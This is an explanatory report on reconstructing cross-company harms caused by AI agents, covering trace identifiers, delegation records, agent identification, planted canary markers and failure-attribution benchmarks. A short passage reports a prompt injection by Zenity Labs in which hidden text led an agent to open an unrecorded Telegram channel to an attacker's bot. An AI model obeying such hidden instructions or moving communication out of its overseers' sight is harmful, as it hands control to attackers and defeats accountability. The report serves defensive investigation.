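The brokers' limit on clock error was one second until 2016, when the SEC approved a cut to 50 milliseconds, according to *Regulatory Notice 16-23* (2016) from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. FINRA's *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017) counts both drift and the delay in receiving the time towards the limit. Brokers must check their clocks before the market opens each day and again as necessary, and keep a log of the results for five years. An investigator can use the log to correct for a clock's known error on a given morning, while an unknown error has to stay in the calculation as uncertainty.

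Two exchanges can put events in order if their timestamps are more than 0.2 milliseconds apart. Two brokers need a gap of more than 100 milliseconds, which would be too coarse for the dispute over the van. Kara Stein, then an SEC commissioner, objected to the brokers' limit before the plan was approved. Markets Media reported that she noted regulators could put only 8% of unrelated equity trades in order if clocks were 50 milliseconds out of step.

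Her figure applies to unrelated trades. For events in the same order, the CAT doesn't have to rely on clocks. When a firm receives, routes, changes, cancels or executes an order, it reports the event and the order's identifiers. The central system then links these identifiers into what the SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) calls a "daisy chain", and gives the whole chain one number. This follows the same principle as happened-before, because the links come from orders passing between firms. Regulators get the final, corrected links at 8 a.m. on the fifth day after the trade.

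In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges first approved a budget of about $249 million for 2025, then cut it to $188 million, and the 2026 budget is about $156 million. The main reason for the overrun is volume. The original plan allowed for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Cloud fees that year were $135 million, or less than a dollar per million events. Storing one firm's agent messages at that rate would cost very little, although the rate excludes the work each broker does to produce its reports.

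Some of the savings make the record less complete. An amendment of March 2026 lets the operators delete data more than three years old and stop producing provisional links unless a regulator asks for them, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs* (2026). If the three-year limit had applied to data on the flash crash, the records might have been deleted before prosecutors charged Sarao. The CAT has also stopped collecting customers' names and other personal details, so regulators need other sources to find out who was behind an order.

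The CAT's legal position is unsettled. A federal appeals court struck down its funding model in July 2025. The SEC approved a two-year replacement in March 2026, as FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model* describes, and opponents have challenged that too. On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal the rule behind the CAT and take direct control of the system, with funding from Congress. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* notes that firms would report substantially the same information and the clock requirements would carry over, and that current reporting duties remain in force in the meantime. The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register. Accounting Today's earlier *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail* suggested that changes were unlikely before late 2027.

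The SEC could impose all this because it already regulated the exchanges and brokers. A hospital, a drug distributor and a haulage company have no common regulator with the same authority over their software. If they want shared clock limits or order numbers, they will probably have to write them into their contracts.

### How soon logs disappear

The insulin sequence lasts about a quarter of a second, which is too short for anyone to save evidence while it happens. The ward doesn't run out until the next morning, so for most of a day nobody knows there is evidence to save. Meanwhile, the systems keep writing to their logs, and many logs delete old entries after a fixed time or to make room for new ones.

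Busy agents shorten the period that a fixed-size log covers. A log with room for a million entries covers almost 28 hours at ten entries a second, but less than 17 minutes at a thousand a second.

There is little evidence on how soon real logs disappear. In Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone*, Brandy Wityak of the security firm LevelBlue describes incidents in which employees used AI tools without approval. She says that logs start to roll over immediately, and that the first to go are probably the firewall records of outbound connections to AI companies' services. These records are often the clearest evidence of what data left the firm and when, but they are frequently gone by the time her team arrives. Evidence that exists only in a computer's memory is even easier to lose, because anything the user does next may overwrite it.

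Wityak also says that on numerous occasions a client has taken three days to report that it can't find its logs or never stored them. Some firms believed they were recording certain events but weren't. This is the experience of one responder, whose firm sells this kind of help, and she gives no retention times. Her clients already had a problem, so their logs may be worse than average. Still, her account fits the Hugging Face case, where important evidence survived partly by luck.

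A firm can automatically preserve the relevant logs whenever an agent does something unusual, such as cutting an order for an essential drug by half, but this protects only the firm's own records. The carrier has no reason to preserve its logs about a van it reassigned without trouble, and by the time the hospital's lawyers write to it, the entry may be gone. Some laws set minimum periods for keeping AI logs, but these help only if they cover the system and events involved in the harm.

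### More incidents than investigators

Even if all the records survive, somebody has to work through them. Chocron and colleagues think existing methods are good enough for individual incidents. They describe the problem as one of "throughput, not feasibility", because each case needs its own search across several organisations with separate records, expertise and permissions.

They draw a comparison with software vulnerabilities, where reports to the main public catalogue rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. In 2025 NIST, which adds technical details to the entries, processed nearly 42,000 of them, 45% more than in any earlier year. Its backlog still grew, and it has had to start choosing which entries to process based on risk.

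The comparison shows that a capable agency can fall behind while working faster than ever, but it is little help in predicting how many agent incidents to expect. Chocron and colleagues cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that 40% of business applications will include task-specific agents by the end of 2026, up from less than 5% in 2025. This is a forecast of adoption, and most of those agents will presumably never cause harm that crosses between firms. But reconstructing events across four companies is much more work than describing a software flaw, so far fewer than 42,000 incidents a year would be enough to overwhelm investigators.

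AI can speed up the reading, as it did for Hugging Face. It helps less with finding the right company, persuading it to search its records, and getting legal permission to see them. If investigators can follow up only some cases, they will probably choose those with large, obvious losses, so they may never investigate an agent that causes many small harms at many firms.

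## Joining records across organisations

To show that the distributor's message reached the carrier before the van left, an investigator must match the entries for that message in the two firms' logs. Many firms match entries within their own systems by giving each request a number that travels with it, which is called distributed tracing. The trace often breaks when a request leaves the firm. Even an unbroken trace may not show whose task an agent was working on.

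### How tracing works inside one firm

Tracing software gives each request a trace identifier and records each operation within the request as a span, which has its own identifier. When one service calls another, it sends the trace identifier and the identifier of its current span. The receiving service then opens a new span in the same trace and records the caller's span as its parent, as OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* explains. These parent links are enough to arrange the spans in a tree without comparing clocks.

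By default, OpenTelemetry sends the identifiers in the format that W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) sets out. W3C is the World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for the web. In this format, a web request carries a line called `traceparent`, which has four parts:

| Part | Length in characters | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 2 | The version of the format |
| Trace-id | 32 | The identifier of the whole trace |
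| Parent-id | 16 | The identifier of the caller's current operation |
| Flags | 2 | Whether the caller may have recorded the request |

A service that takes part in the trace keeps the trace-id, replaces the parent-id with the identifier of its current operation, and sends the new line with any calls it makes. If no line arrives, the service starts a new trace.

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent is working in trace 7f and changes the insulin order in span a1 (real identifiers are longer). The agent sends "7f, a1" to the hospital's order system, which logs span b2 with a1 as its parent and sends "7f, b2" to the database. If the order system didn't pass the identifiers on, the database would start a new trace, and its entry would look unrelated to the agent.

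*Backstitch* (Dang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares this failure to a parcel depot that forwards a package without scanning it. The package arrives, but its tracking record has a gap. The study found that 673 of 1,133 services at a large video platform had at least one such break in July 2025. The breaks are easy to miss because the requests still succeed.

Scheduled maintenance and other background jobs never have a parent, so an entry without one does not prove that a link is missing. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 calls that appeared to have no parent. Only 15.6% had lost their connection to a user's request, while in 53.3% either no user's request had caused the call or engineers had detached it on purpose. An entry can also have several parents. If the hospital's order system combines requests from three wards into one order, a single parent-id can't represent all three.

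The platform cut its rate of breaks from 20.12% to 8.55% in 112 days, using an AI system that re-ran requests and read source code to find where the identifiers got lost. The platform could do this because it controlled the software. An investigator of the insulin case would need four firms to cooperate, and fixing the software would help only with later requests.

Firms may also record only some of their traces, because recording everything is impractical at high volumes. W3C gives the example of keeping one trace in 100 at random. If four firms each did this independently, all four would record the same request only once in 100 million. One of the flags in `traceparent` lets a caller signal that it may have recorded a request, so that the services it calls can record it too, though they don't have to.

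### Where the link breaks between firms

The main agent protocols have a place for trace identifiers, and the July release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) standardised the names of the relevant fields. A trace that starts in a host application can now follow a tool call to the server and on to whatever the server calls, and appear as a single tree. But this works only if everyone passes the identifiers on. The Model Context Protocol document that defines the fields covers only what to do when someone sends them, and A2A's enterprise guidance recommends that agents pass them on but doesn't require it.

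The same Model Context Protocol release removed the protocol's session identifier so that any copy of a server can handle any request. Each request now carries the calling application's name and version, and developers who want to link several requests must create their own identifier. Without one, or a trace identifier, a server's owner may have little more than the time and the account to work out which requests belonged together.

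Firms also have reasons to break the link on purpose. OpenTelemetry warns that outsiders could send forged identifiers to corrupt a firm's traces, and that the identifiers a firm sends out might reveal how its systems or business work. It suggests that firms consider ignoring identifiers from untrusted sources and not sending their own to external services. W3C considers the privacy risk more theoretical than practical. It allows firms to restart traces but wants them to do so as rarely as possible. If the distributor withholds its identifiers, the carrier starts a new trace, and each firm may then have a complete trace of its own work with nothing to connect it to the other's.

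A firm can protect its own traces and still link them to another firm's. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, lets customers continue an incoming trace (the default), ignore it, or restart it. Restarting creates a new trace but stores the incoming identifiers as a link, which an investigator could later check against the sender's records. Restarting seems the best setting for dealing with other firms, because a forged identifier could not take over the firm's own trace.

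Differences in format also make records harder to join. Some tracing systems can handle only shorter identifiers, and W3C recommends that they keep the right-hand end of the trace-id. Searching such a system for the full identifier may therefore miss the entry. Firms may also describe the same step in different terms. OpenTelemetry has conventions for recording what agents do, but according to *The Two-Ledger Model* (November 2026), their overall status was still "Development". Reid and colleagues add that vendors may adopt different standards or implement the same one differently, and that no institution is clearly responsible for making their identity systems work together.

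An identifier shared between firms can lead an investigator only to what the other firm recorded and is willing to share. A2A hides the other agent's workings but gives the calling agent a task identifier and the states that the task passes through, as the Agentic AI Foundation explains. The hospital and the distributor could use this identifier to match their entries. But the distributor's request to the carrier would be a separate task, so the investigator would also need a record from the distributor that links the two tasks. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a firm using a model vendor's closed service cannot compel the vendor to disclose the model's reasoning.

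A trace may also record what an agent asked for instead of what happened. *ExecWeave* (2026) notes that unless someone has set up a tool to record its own operations, the application's spans do not independently establish that the tool had any effect. A span labelled "cancel delivery" might show only that the distributor's agent sent the instruction. The investigator would need the delivery system's own record to find out whether the delivery was cancelled at that moment.

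Shared accounts cause a different kind of break. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes an "attribution gap", in which a call comes from a known system with a valid credential and passes every check, but nobody can trace it to a task that a person authorised. If three hospital departments use one purchasing agent under one account, the distributor sees the same customer every time, so even complete logs can't show which department wanted the order reduced.

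Reid and colleagues use the term "broken attribution chain" for cases in which agents from different organisations interact and investigators cannot join the organisations' records to reconstruct events. They think organisations with shared rules can now solve this problem by combining signed logs with shared identities. Without shared identities, investigators might join the logs and still trace events to an agent that belongs to no participant.

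This solution has to be in place before the harm occurs. In the insulin case, the firms have only their separate logs. *When Agentic Trust Crosses Organizational Boundaries* (2026) observes that each organisation can use such logs to contain an incident, but that neither side's account settles a dispute if the records conflict. The distributor could stop its agent from cancelling more deliveries that morning, but it would still not know whether the van had left before the cancellation.

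### Influence without messages

Trace identifiers travel with messages, but an agent can influence another without sending it a message. Suppose the carrier's agent raises its prices on a public freight exchange, and the distributor's agent reads the new prices and cancels deliveries that would now lose money. The exchange may have a record of who changed the prices, and the distributor's log may show that its agent read the page. But the two entries share no identifier, and the page may have changed again by the time anyone looks.

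Reid and colleagues describe how this could happen on a larger scale. One seller cuts its price slightly, and many buying agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response to the surge, and the agents all move to the next cheapest seller, which does the same. Each agent reacts to prices that the others helped to set. Even perfect traces of every purchase would not link one buyer's decision to another's.

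Agents can also affect one another through tools. An agent might publish a faulty tool in a public registry, where other firms' agents use it months later. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK AI Security Institute which found that the share of MCP server tools with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in early 2025 to 62% a year later. Most of those tools came from coding agents. Signs of authorship don't show which agent wrote a tool, or whether anyone used it.

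Sometimes messages exist, but on a channel that nobody thought to record. Reid and colleagues report that the security firm Zenity Labs hid instructions in text that an agent read, which led the agent to set up a new chat connection. The agent then accepted Telegram messages from a bot that Zenity Labs controlled. If an attacker did the same to the hospital's agent, the hospital might have perfect records of its official channels but no record of the attacker's messages.

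### Which delegation covered an action

An agent often works on several tasks at once, and a record of its actions may not show which task each action belonged to. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) prove that ordinary logs and traces are not enough, in general, to match actions to tasks. They propose a gateway and a record format to supply the missing information. They work at Splunk, a Cisco company that sells log analysis.

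Their proof uses the following terms:

- $E$ is the set of observed events, such as reading a file or posting a message.
- $\text{attr}$ gives each event's ordinary details, such as the actor, action, resource, outcome and time.
- $R_{\text{causal}} \subseteq E \times E$ is the set of links between events that traces record.
- $D$ is the set of delegations.
- $R_{\text{auth}} \subseteq D \times E$ matches delegations to events, so that $(d, e)$ belongs to it if event $e$ took place under delegation $d$.

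Investigators can see the events, their details and the links between them. They want to know $R_{\text{auth}}$, which standard records leave out. Let $T$ stand for the three things that investigators can see. Mishra and Sharad represent record-keeping as a function $F$ that takes the full facts and returns only $T$:

$$F(T, D, R_{\text{auth}}) = T$$

Now suppose there are two delegations, $d_1$ and $d_2$, and at least two events. Let $S$ and $S'$ be two different groups of events, each containing some but not all of the events. In one possible history, $d_1$ covers the events in $S$ and $d_2$ covers the rest. In another, $d_1$ covers the events in $S'$ and $d_2$ covers the rest. $F$ returns the same record for both histories because it discards $R_{\text{auth}}$. The true assignment is therefore not identifiable, meaning that no analysis of the record can determine it.

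Mishra and Sharad illustrate this with six events from one agent that is working under two delegations. The agent uses Drive for files, Slack for messages and Confluence for wiki pages. They compare an assignment by trace with an assignment by tool, in which $d_1$ covers whatever happened in Drive. As printed, these are the same assignment, because trace A contains all the Drive events and nothing else. The example works if $d_2$ covers the Slack events and $d_1$ covers everything else:

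| Event | Trace | Assigned by trace | Slack assigned separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read a Drive file | A | $d_1$ | $d_1$ |
| 2. Read Slack messages | B | $d_2$ | $d_2$ |
| 3. Read another Drive file | A | $d_1$ | $d_1$ |
| 4. Read a Confluence page | B | $d_2$ | $d_1$ |
| 5. Post to Slack | B | $d_2$ | $d_2$ |
| 6. Write a Drive file | A | $d_1$ | $d_1$ |

The two assignments differ only in event 4. If the Confluence page was confidential and only the person behind $d_1$ had the right to see it, the agent exceeded its authority under the first assignment but not under the second. The logs and traces would be identical in both cases. There are $2^6 - 2 = 62$ ways to divide six events between two delegations so that each covers at least one, and all 62 fit this record.

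A trace often does not correspond to a single task. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that one delegation can produce several traces, and that one trace can contain work under several delegations if the software handles tasks together. In an example from Mishra and Sharad, one agent acts for one user and each of five events has its own trace. Grouping the events by time suggests one task, by tool two, and by trace five.

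### Why a session number is not enough

An obvious remedy is to stamp each event with a session or task number. Mishra and Sharad explain why this fails when agents behave as they often do:

- An agent that retries a failed step may start a new session, so one delegation ends up with several numbers.
- Agents that share a task may run in separate systems, each of which issues its own session numbers. If they work in parallel, there may be no causal link between their actions that would join the sessions.
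- An agent that delegates part of its task to another creates a chain of authority, but a plain session number does not show which delegation came from which.

A number would help join the records if the system issued it with the delegation, kept it through every retry, and recorded the parent of each further delegation. The number would then identify the delegation instead of the session.

Mishra and Sharad simulated 100,000 agents to test how well ordinary methods join records. One method grouped events by trace identifier and used session or task numbers, where available, for events without one. It recovered a median of 6% of a delegation's events when agents ran searches in parallel across several tools, and 4% when agents often retried. In a scenario with cooperating agents, the median was 100%, but only because the simulation happened to give each delegation a single connected trace.

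Grouping events that happened close together recovered far more of each delegation but risked mixing in events from other tasks. The researchers chose conditions that make reconstruction hard, so the results don't show how often real investigations would fail.

### Two tasks at the hospital

Suppose the hospital's purchasing agent was working on two tasks at 10:00. A pharmacist had asked it to match insulin orders to expected demand, and a finance manager had asked it to reduce spending on overstocked drugs. The agent used one account for both. The hospital's log shows four events, which fit at least two histories:

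| Time | Event | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00.120 | Reads the demand forecast | Pharmacy task | Pharmacy task |
| 10:00:00.150 | Reads the stock levels | Pharmacy task | Finance task |
| 10:00:00.170 | Reads the drugs budget | Finance task | Finance task |
| 10:00:00.240 | Cuts the insulin order | Pharmacy task | Finance task |

In history A, the agent cut the order on the pharmacist's instruction. In history B, it acted for the finance manager, who may have had no authority over essential drugs. More accurate clocks would not help tell these histories apart, and the other firms' logs show only that the order came from the hospital.

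Mishra and Sharad's proof applies only if the ordinary fields do not reveal the delegation. A real order might reveal it by quoting a budget code or a task reference. Permissions can also help, because history B would be impossible if the hospital's systems prevented the finance task from changing insulin orders. Investigators may therefore still be able to match an action to a task, but they can't count on ordinary logs being enough.

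The result also concerns authority, not causation. Suppose history B is correct, but the forecast that the agent had read for the pharmacist was still in its context when it turned to the finance task, and it would not have cut the order without that forecast. The finance task would still authorise the cut, even though the forecast helped cause it.

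## Finding who runs an agent

Logs and delegation records are useful only to an investigator who knows which firms to ask for them. In the insulin case, the hospital has a contract with its forecasting firm, so it knows whom to call about the estimate. Suppose instead that the estimate came from an impostor, an unknown agent that had been sending plausible figures to several hospitals. The hospital would have the messages but would not know who ran the agent.

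### What the victim and the vendor can see

When an agent uses a hosted model, the operator's software connects separately to the model vendor and to outside systems, in this case the hospital's ordering system. This split causes the observability gap between victim and vendor. The hospital sees only the connection to its ordering system, which may come from a cloud provider's address. The vendor sees only the text that the model reads and its replies, so it can't tell whether the operator sends a prediction of lower insulin demand to a hospital or files it in a spreadsheet.

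Chocron and colleagues give the example of a badly configured price-monitoring agent that sends another company millions of queries an hour. That company notices its service slowing down but can't tell whose account is behind the traffic.

Methods for recognising AI-written text don't identify an agent's operator. A watermark, a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its output, can at best show which model wrote a message. Many operators may use that model, and only the vendor can look up their accounts. Investigators have to give the vendor something to search for.

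### Planting a marker

Chocron and colleagues propose planting markers, which they call canaries, in text that the agent will read. Their protocol has four steps:

1. An authorised party works out how the agent makes contact and what it has to read. It draws up a list of possible markers, picks several at random, keeps the choice secret and works them into that text.
2. It notes when the agent read the text, then sends the markers and a narrow time window to each participating vendor. The window allows for queues and clock errors.
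3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in the window and ranks those whose input contains enough of the markers.
4. The vendor acts on the matches itself, for example by suspending an account, or returns them to the authorised party for investigation or legal process.

If the agent accepts messages, the authorised party can write to it. Otherwise the party must predict where the agent will go next, leave markers there and set up an alert for when the agent reads them. If the prediction is wrong, the search finds nothing, but it doesn't implicate anyone else.

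A marker can be an exact piece of text, such as an invented case number in a reply to the impostor. Vendors can find these markers easily, but ordinary processing may destroy them before they reach the model. A phone agent may transcribe the number wrongly, and a browsing agent may leave it out when summarising the page.

Markers based on meaning survive rewording. Examples are a caller's anger, a conversational habit or the purpose of a web page, and the vendor detects them with a trained classifier. Since many callers are angry, a single marker of this kind identifies nobody, so the protocol looks for a combination. Let $K$ be the secret set of $k$ markers and $F$ the set of properties that the classifier finds in a session. The session matches if

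$$|F \cap K| \geq m$$

where $m$ is the number of markers that the vendor requires. If five markers each occurred naturally in 10% of sessions, independently of one another, only about 0.9% of sessions would contain three or more by chance. Real properties often occur together, so Chocron and colleagues measured the false matches instead of calculating them.

### How well the markers worked

The researchers tested agents that hold conversations, read web pages and solve hacking exercises. With five meaning-based markers in each session, they report these results for operators that did nothing to avoid detection:

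| Setting | Material | Unmarked sessions for measuring false matches | Markers required | Marked sessions found | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Synthetic, 12 turns each | 180,000 | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 10,000 real pages to mark | About 200,000 | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 15 custom challenges | 150 | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

A stricter threshold reduces false matches but misses more of the right sessions. Requiring all five markers on web pages cut false matches to 2.0% and detection to 86.3%. For conversations, requiring six of nine markers gave 0.2% false matches and 79.0% detection.

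Even a low false-match rate can produce a long list of sessions. If 10,000 sessions were active in the window, a 1.5% rate would return about 150 unrelated ones. A 0.2% rate would return about 20, but the search would miss the right session about a fifth of the time. A large vendor may have far more sessions to search. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the matches as candidates for a vendor's abuse team to review.

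Exact-text markers did better. The search found every reference code in the conversations and every random identifier that reached the model in the hacking exercises. Placement mattered because software often strips out hidden parts of a page. The visible markers the researchers report on reached the model more than 60% of the time, even when another language model had first extracted the page's content.

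Searching for exact text also takes little compute. In tests that used 2,000 to 13,000 documents in place of sessions, search time grew in proportion to the number of documents. Searching tokens, the units in which a vendor already stores model inputs, was about twice as fast as searching characters. The vendor has to search only the sessions in the window, however large its full log is. Meaning-based markers take more compute because the vendor has to run a classifier on each of those sessions.

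These results come from laboratory tests that used no real vendor logs. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data and may have inflated the detection rates.

An operator that wants to stay hidden can interfere with what its agent reads. Exact-text markers offer little protection against this. Meaning-based markers are harder to defeat because they use properties that carry information the agent needs, so removing them also makes the agent worse at its job. In the hacking exercises with seven markers, targeted interference cut the agent's success rate from 31% to 9%, and the vendor could still find 84% of marked sessions. With five markers the agent did no worse, although that comparison rests on only 28 sessions. Detection was less reliable in conversations, where it fell from 96% to 19% with five markers. With nine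 it fell only to 85%, and the agent lost over a quarter of the names and numbers in the text. The protocol thus seems dependable for finding careless operators but much less so for determined ones.

Chocron and colleagues designed the protocol for large numbers of incidents, since they concede that ordinary investigation is enough for a single one. But someone still has to review every list of candidates, so when there are many incidents, the false-match rate may matter more than the detection rate.

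### Identifying agents in advance

If agents identified themselves from the start, investigators would have less need to search. Alan Chan and co-authors developed this idea in three papers. The first, *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), suggested that a unique identifier could link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session, its own identifier. The identifier could carry or link to further details, including earlier incidents and the instance that created this one. The link to the creating instance would help investigators trace hundreds of agents back to one that started them. Existing identifiers are inadequate for this. An account distinguishes between users, but not between two agents that belong to the same user. An access token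 for a hotel-booking service can't identify its holder to an airline, and an attacker can copy an agent's name.

An identifier is trustworthy only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge one in another issuer's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. The issuer also has to bind each identifier to what its agent sends, so that nobody can use it for a different agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that attackers could steal identifiers or use them to target particular agents and their users. In 2024 Chan and his co-authors recommended only limited experiments with identifiers, and thought services should still admit agents without them.

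### What is in use in 2026

Several schemes now identify the service that runs an agent. One is Web Bot Auth, in which the service signs each web request with a private key and publishes the matching public key on its own domain (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Web Bot Auth*). A website can then check which service sent the request. Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for many websites, prefers this method. Its directory of known bots and agents has passed 800 entries, according to Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access*.

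Many agents remain hard to recognise. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. Seven had published, stable names and network addresses that a website could check, while six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. Some developers may have started signing requests since.

Payment networks also vet agents before letting them shop. Visa's *Security and Trust* calls its vetting process "Know Your Agent". An approved agent signs its request to a shop, and the shop checks the signature with the agent's public key, as Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* explains. The key must match an entry in Visa's registry of approved agents, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*. The first specifications covered only Visa's network. American Express also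 plans to use Web Bot Auth, the trade publication Digital Transactions reports.

The shop can learn from a valid signature which service to contact, but not necessarily which customer the agent was serving. In November 2026 Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, which issues digital proof that someone is human, proposed that website operators choose how much identification to require. They might require none on a low-risk page. On other pages they could require an identifier that lasts for one session, one that links a user's sessions, or, for the riskiest actions, one that follows the person across services. The two companies have not given a timetable.

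Without such a scheme, an agent often signs in with its customer's password. Help Net Security's *Descope Envoy brings AI agent authentication to consumer apps* (2026) points out that the website's logs then show an ordinary human login. Amazon responded in September by blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, and JPMorgan Chase blocked outside agents from customer accounts in October. The company Proof has since launched x401, which lets a website ask an agent to prove whom it acts for and what that person approved. PYMNTS's *Proof launches x401 so AI agents can prove who they represent* carries the company's announcement, which gives no usage figures.

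A credential also doesn't prove that a language model took part. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that a simple script can use an authenticated agent's identity.

Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reports that NIST, in the US, is still working out baseline requirements for identifying agents and distinguishing them from people, after its February concept paper drew about 650 responses. China released seven technical documents in June that set out a common system. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) explains that each agent gets a unique code from a registration service, which can later suspend or revoke it, and that agents must authenticate each other before they interact. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026) describes the documents as guidance. Registration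 services issued more than 2,000 codes at a promotional event, according to Lin and Zhang's *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* (2026), so adoption was still at an early stage in July.

### Privacy

Identifying an agent can also expose the person it works for. Agent identification was a recurring theme at a recent meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The meeting led Flanagan (2026) to ask, in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, why anyone wants to identify agents at all and what identification means for the people behind them.

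A separate Chinese system, due to launch in the third quarter of 2026, is designed to make agents traceable without showing every website who owns them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works for individuals. The Ministry of Public Security verifies a person's identity and gives the State Information Center, another government body, a reference number in place of a name. The center links this number to the person's agents, so neither body alone knows both who the person is and which agents are theirs. A website learns only that an agent has a verified principal, and keeps a record of the proof. To trace the agent, a legal authority has to compel the center to hand over the number and then the ministry to hand over the name.

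Several of the people who wrote the paper work for organisations involved in the system, but the paper openly describes the system's limits. A state that can compel both bodies can identify anyone, and no cryptography prevents this. Registration is voluntary. An agent's sub-agents may share its key, in which case a trace can't show which of them acted. The registered person may also be a front for somebody else.

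Chocron and colleagues' protocol requires no registration, and the vendor reveals only the sessions that match. However, the vendor has to keep what its customers send, and each search also covers the sessions of people who have done nothing wrong. The protocol could also be used to identify a journalist who runs a research agent. The researchers want vendors to accept requests only from authorised parties, log those requests, and review the results before acting, but the protection this gives would depend heavily on who counts as authorised.

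### When the search fails

The protocol assumes an honest vendor. If a vendor reports no match, outsiders can't tell whether the agent ran elsewhere, the search missed it, or the vendor withheld the match. A vendor is most tempted to stay silent when the agent is its own, as in the RubyGems case. An authority could partly check a vendor by secretly running its own marked agents on the service and seeing whether the vendor finds them.

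If an operator runs a model on its own machines, there is no vendor to ask, and Chocron and colleagues leave such agents outside the protocol's scope. Registration can cover these agents, and in the Chinese system agents run on hardware the principal controls. But someone planning harm has little reason to register. A website can turn unregistered agents away, which may prevent some harm but won't reveal who sent them.

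Investigators also can't plant a marker for an agent that has stopped reading, as the impostor's agent might have done by the time the ward ran out of insulin. They may still be able to use text the agent read earlier, because Chocron and colleagues count any passage of an agent's input as an exact-text marker if it is long enough and unique within the search window. Suppose the hospital's system had automatically acknowledged the impostor's estimate with a unique order number. If the impostor's model had read the acknowledgement, its vendor could search for that number weeks later, provided the hospital had kept its message and the vendor still had its logs. A firm could prepare by putting a unique reference in every message it sends to an outside agent.

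Even a correct match identifies only the account. An honest operator's agent may have followed instructions that an attacker hid on a web page. The search would then lead to the operator, although the attacker's instructions caused the harm.

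## Testing which step made the difference

Once the investigators of the insulin case have joined the four logs, put the events in order and found out who ran each agent, they still don't know which action made the difference. An action is a but-for cause of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Investigators can try to judge from the joined log what would have happened without an action, or re-run the agents with one thing changed.

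### Finding the decisive step by reading

Giving the log to a language model and asking where things went wrong takes fewer resources. Who&When, a benchmark published in 2025, measures how well this works. It contains 184 logs of tasks at which a team of cooperating agents failed. Annotators marked the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have let the task succeed. Software assembled the teams in 126 of the logs, which average 8.7 steps, and people designed the teams in the other 58, which average 51.6.

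The first results were poor. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reports that the best scores in that work were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step.

Scores have risen a lot since then. The best result on all 184 logs seems to be from *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which identified the right agent in 72.3% of them and the right step in 52.7%. Its software maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, looks for steps that may have broken the task's requirements, and follows their effects through the map. In one log, an agent retrieved a ranking of films at step 12, and another agent overlooked one of those films at step 16. The error showed only at step 19, when the final answer listed five films instead of six, but the software correctly traced it to step 16.

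Part of the improvement comes from organising the log better. Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, had the model Claude Opus 5 find the decisive step in the shorter logs. It succeeded 46.4% of the time with the raw log and 55.2% with a graph of the run that it could explore. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, instead trained a small program to rank steps by a language model's internal activity as it reads the log.

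| Method | Logs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the original methods (2025) | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When, all | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, software-assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, human-designed teams | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, software-assembled teams | not given | 45.4% |
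| Jin and colleagues | Who&When, human-designed teams | not given | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | 85.4% (of 89 logs) | 80.3% |
| Jin and colleagues | Who&When Pro, 1,251 text logs | not given | 91.4% |

The last two rows use *Who&When Pro*, a newer and larger benchmark. To build it, researchers replayed a successful run exactly up to some step and then injected a failure, so they knew where each of the 12,326 failures began. Injected failures seem much easier to find than natural ones. When Deng and colleagues gave the model GLM-5.2 the whole log, it found the right step 17.9% of the time on Who&When and 69.7% on the new benchmark. The score of 91.4% also came from a program trained on other runs from the same benchmark. When Jin and colleagues trained their program on separate data and tested it on a third benchmark, TraceElephant, it scored 27% and 36% on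 the two parts.

The results on Who&When are therefore the better guide for a real harm, but they may still be too optimistic. Each Who&When log comes from a single system and lists the steps in order, whereas logs from four firms would come from separate systems and would not give the steps in one sequence.

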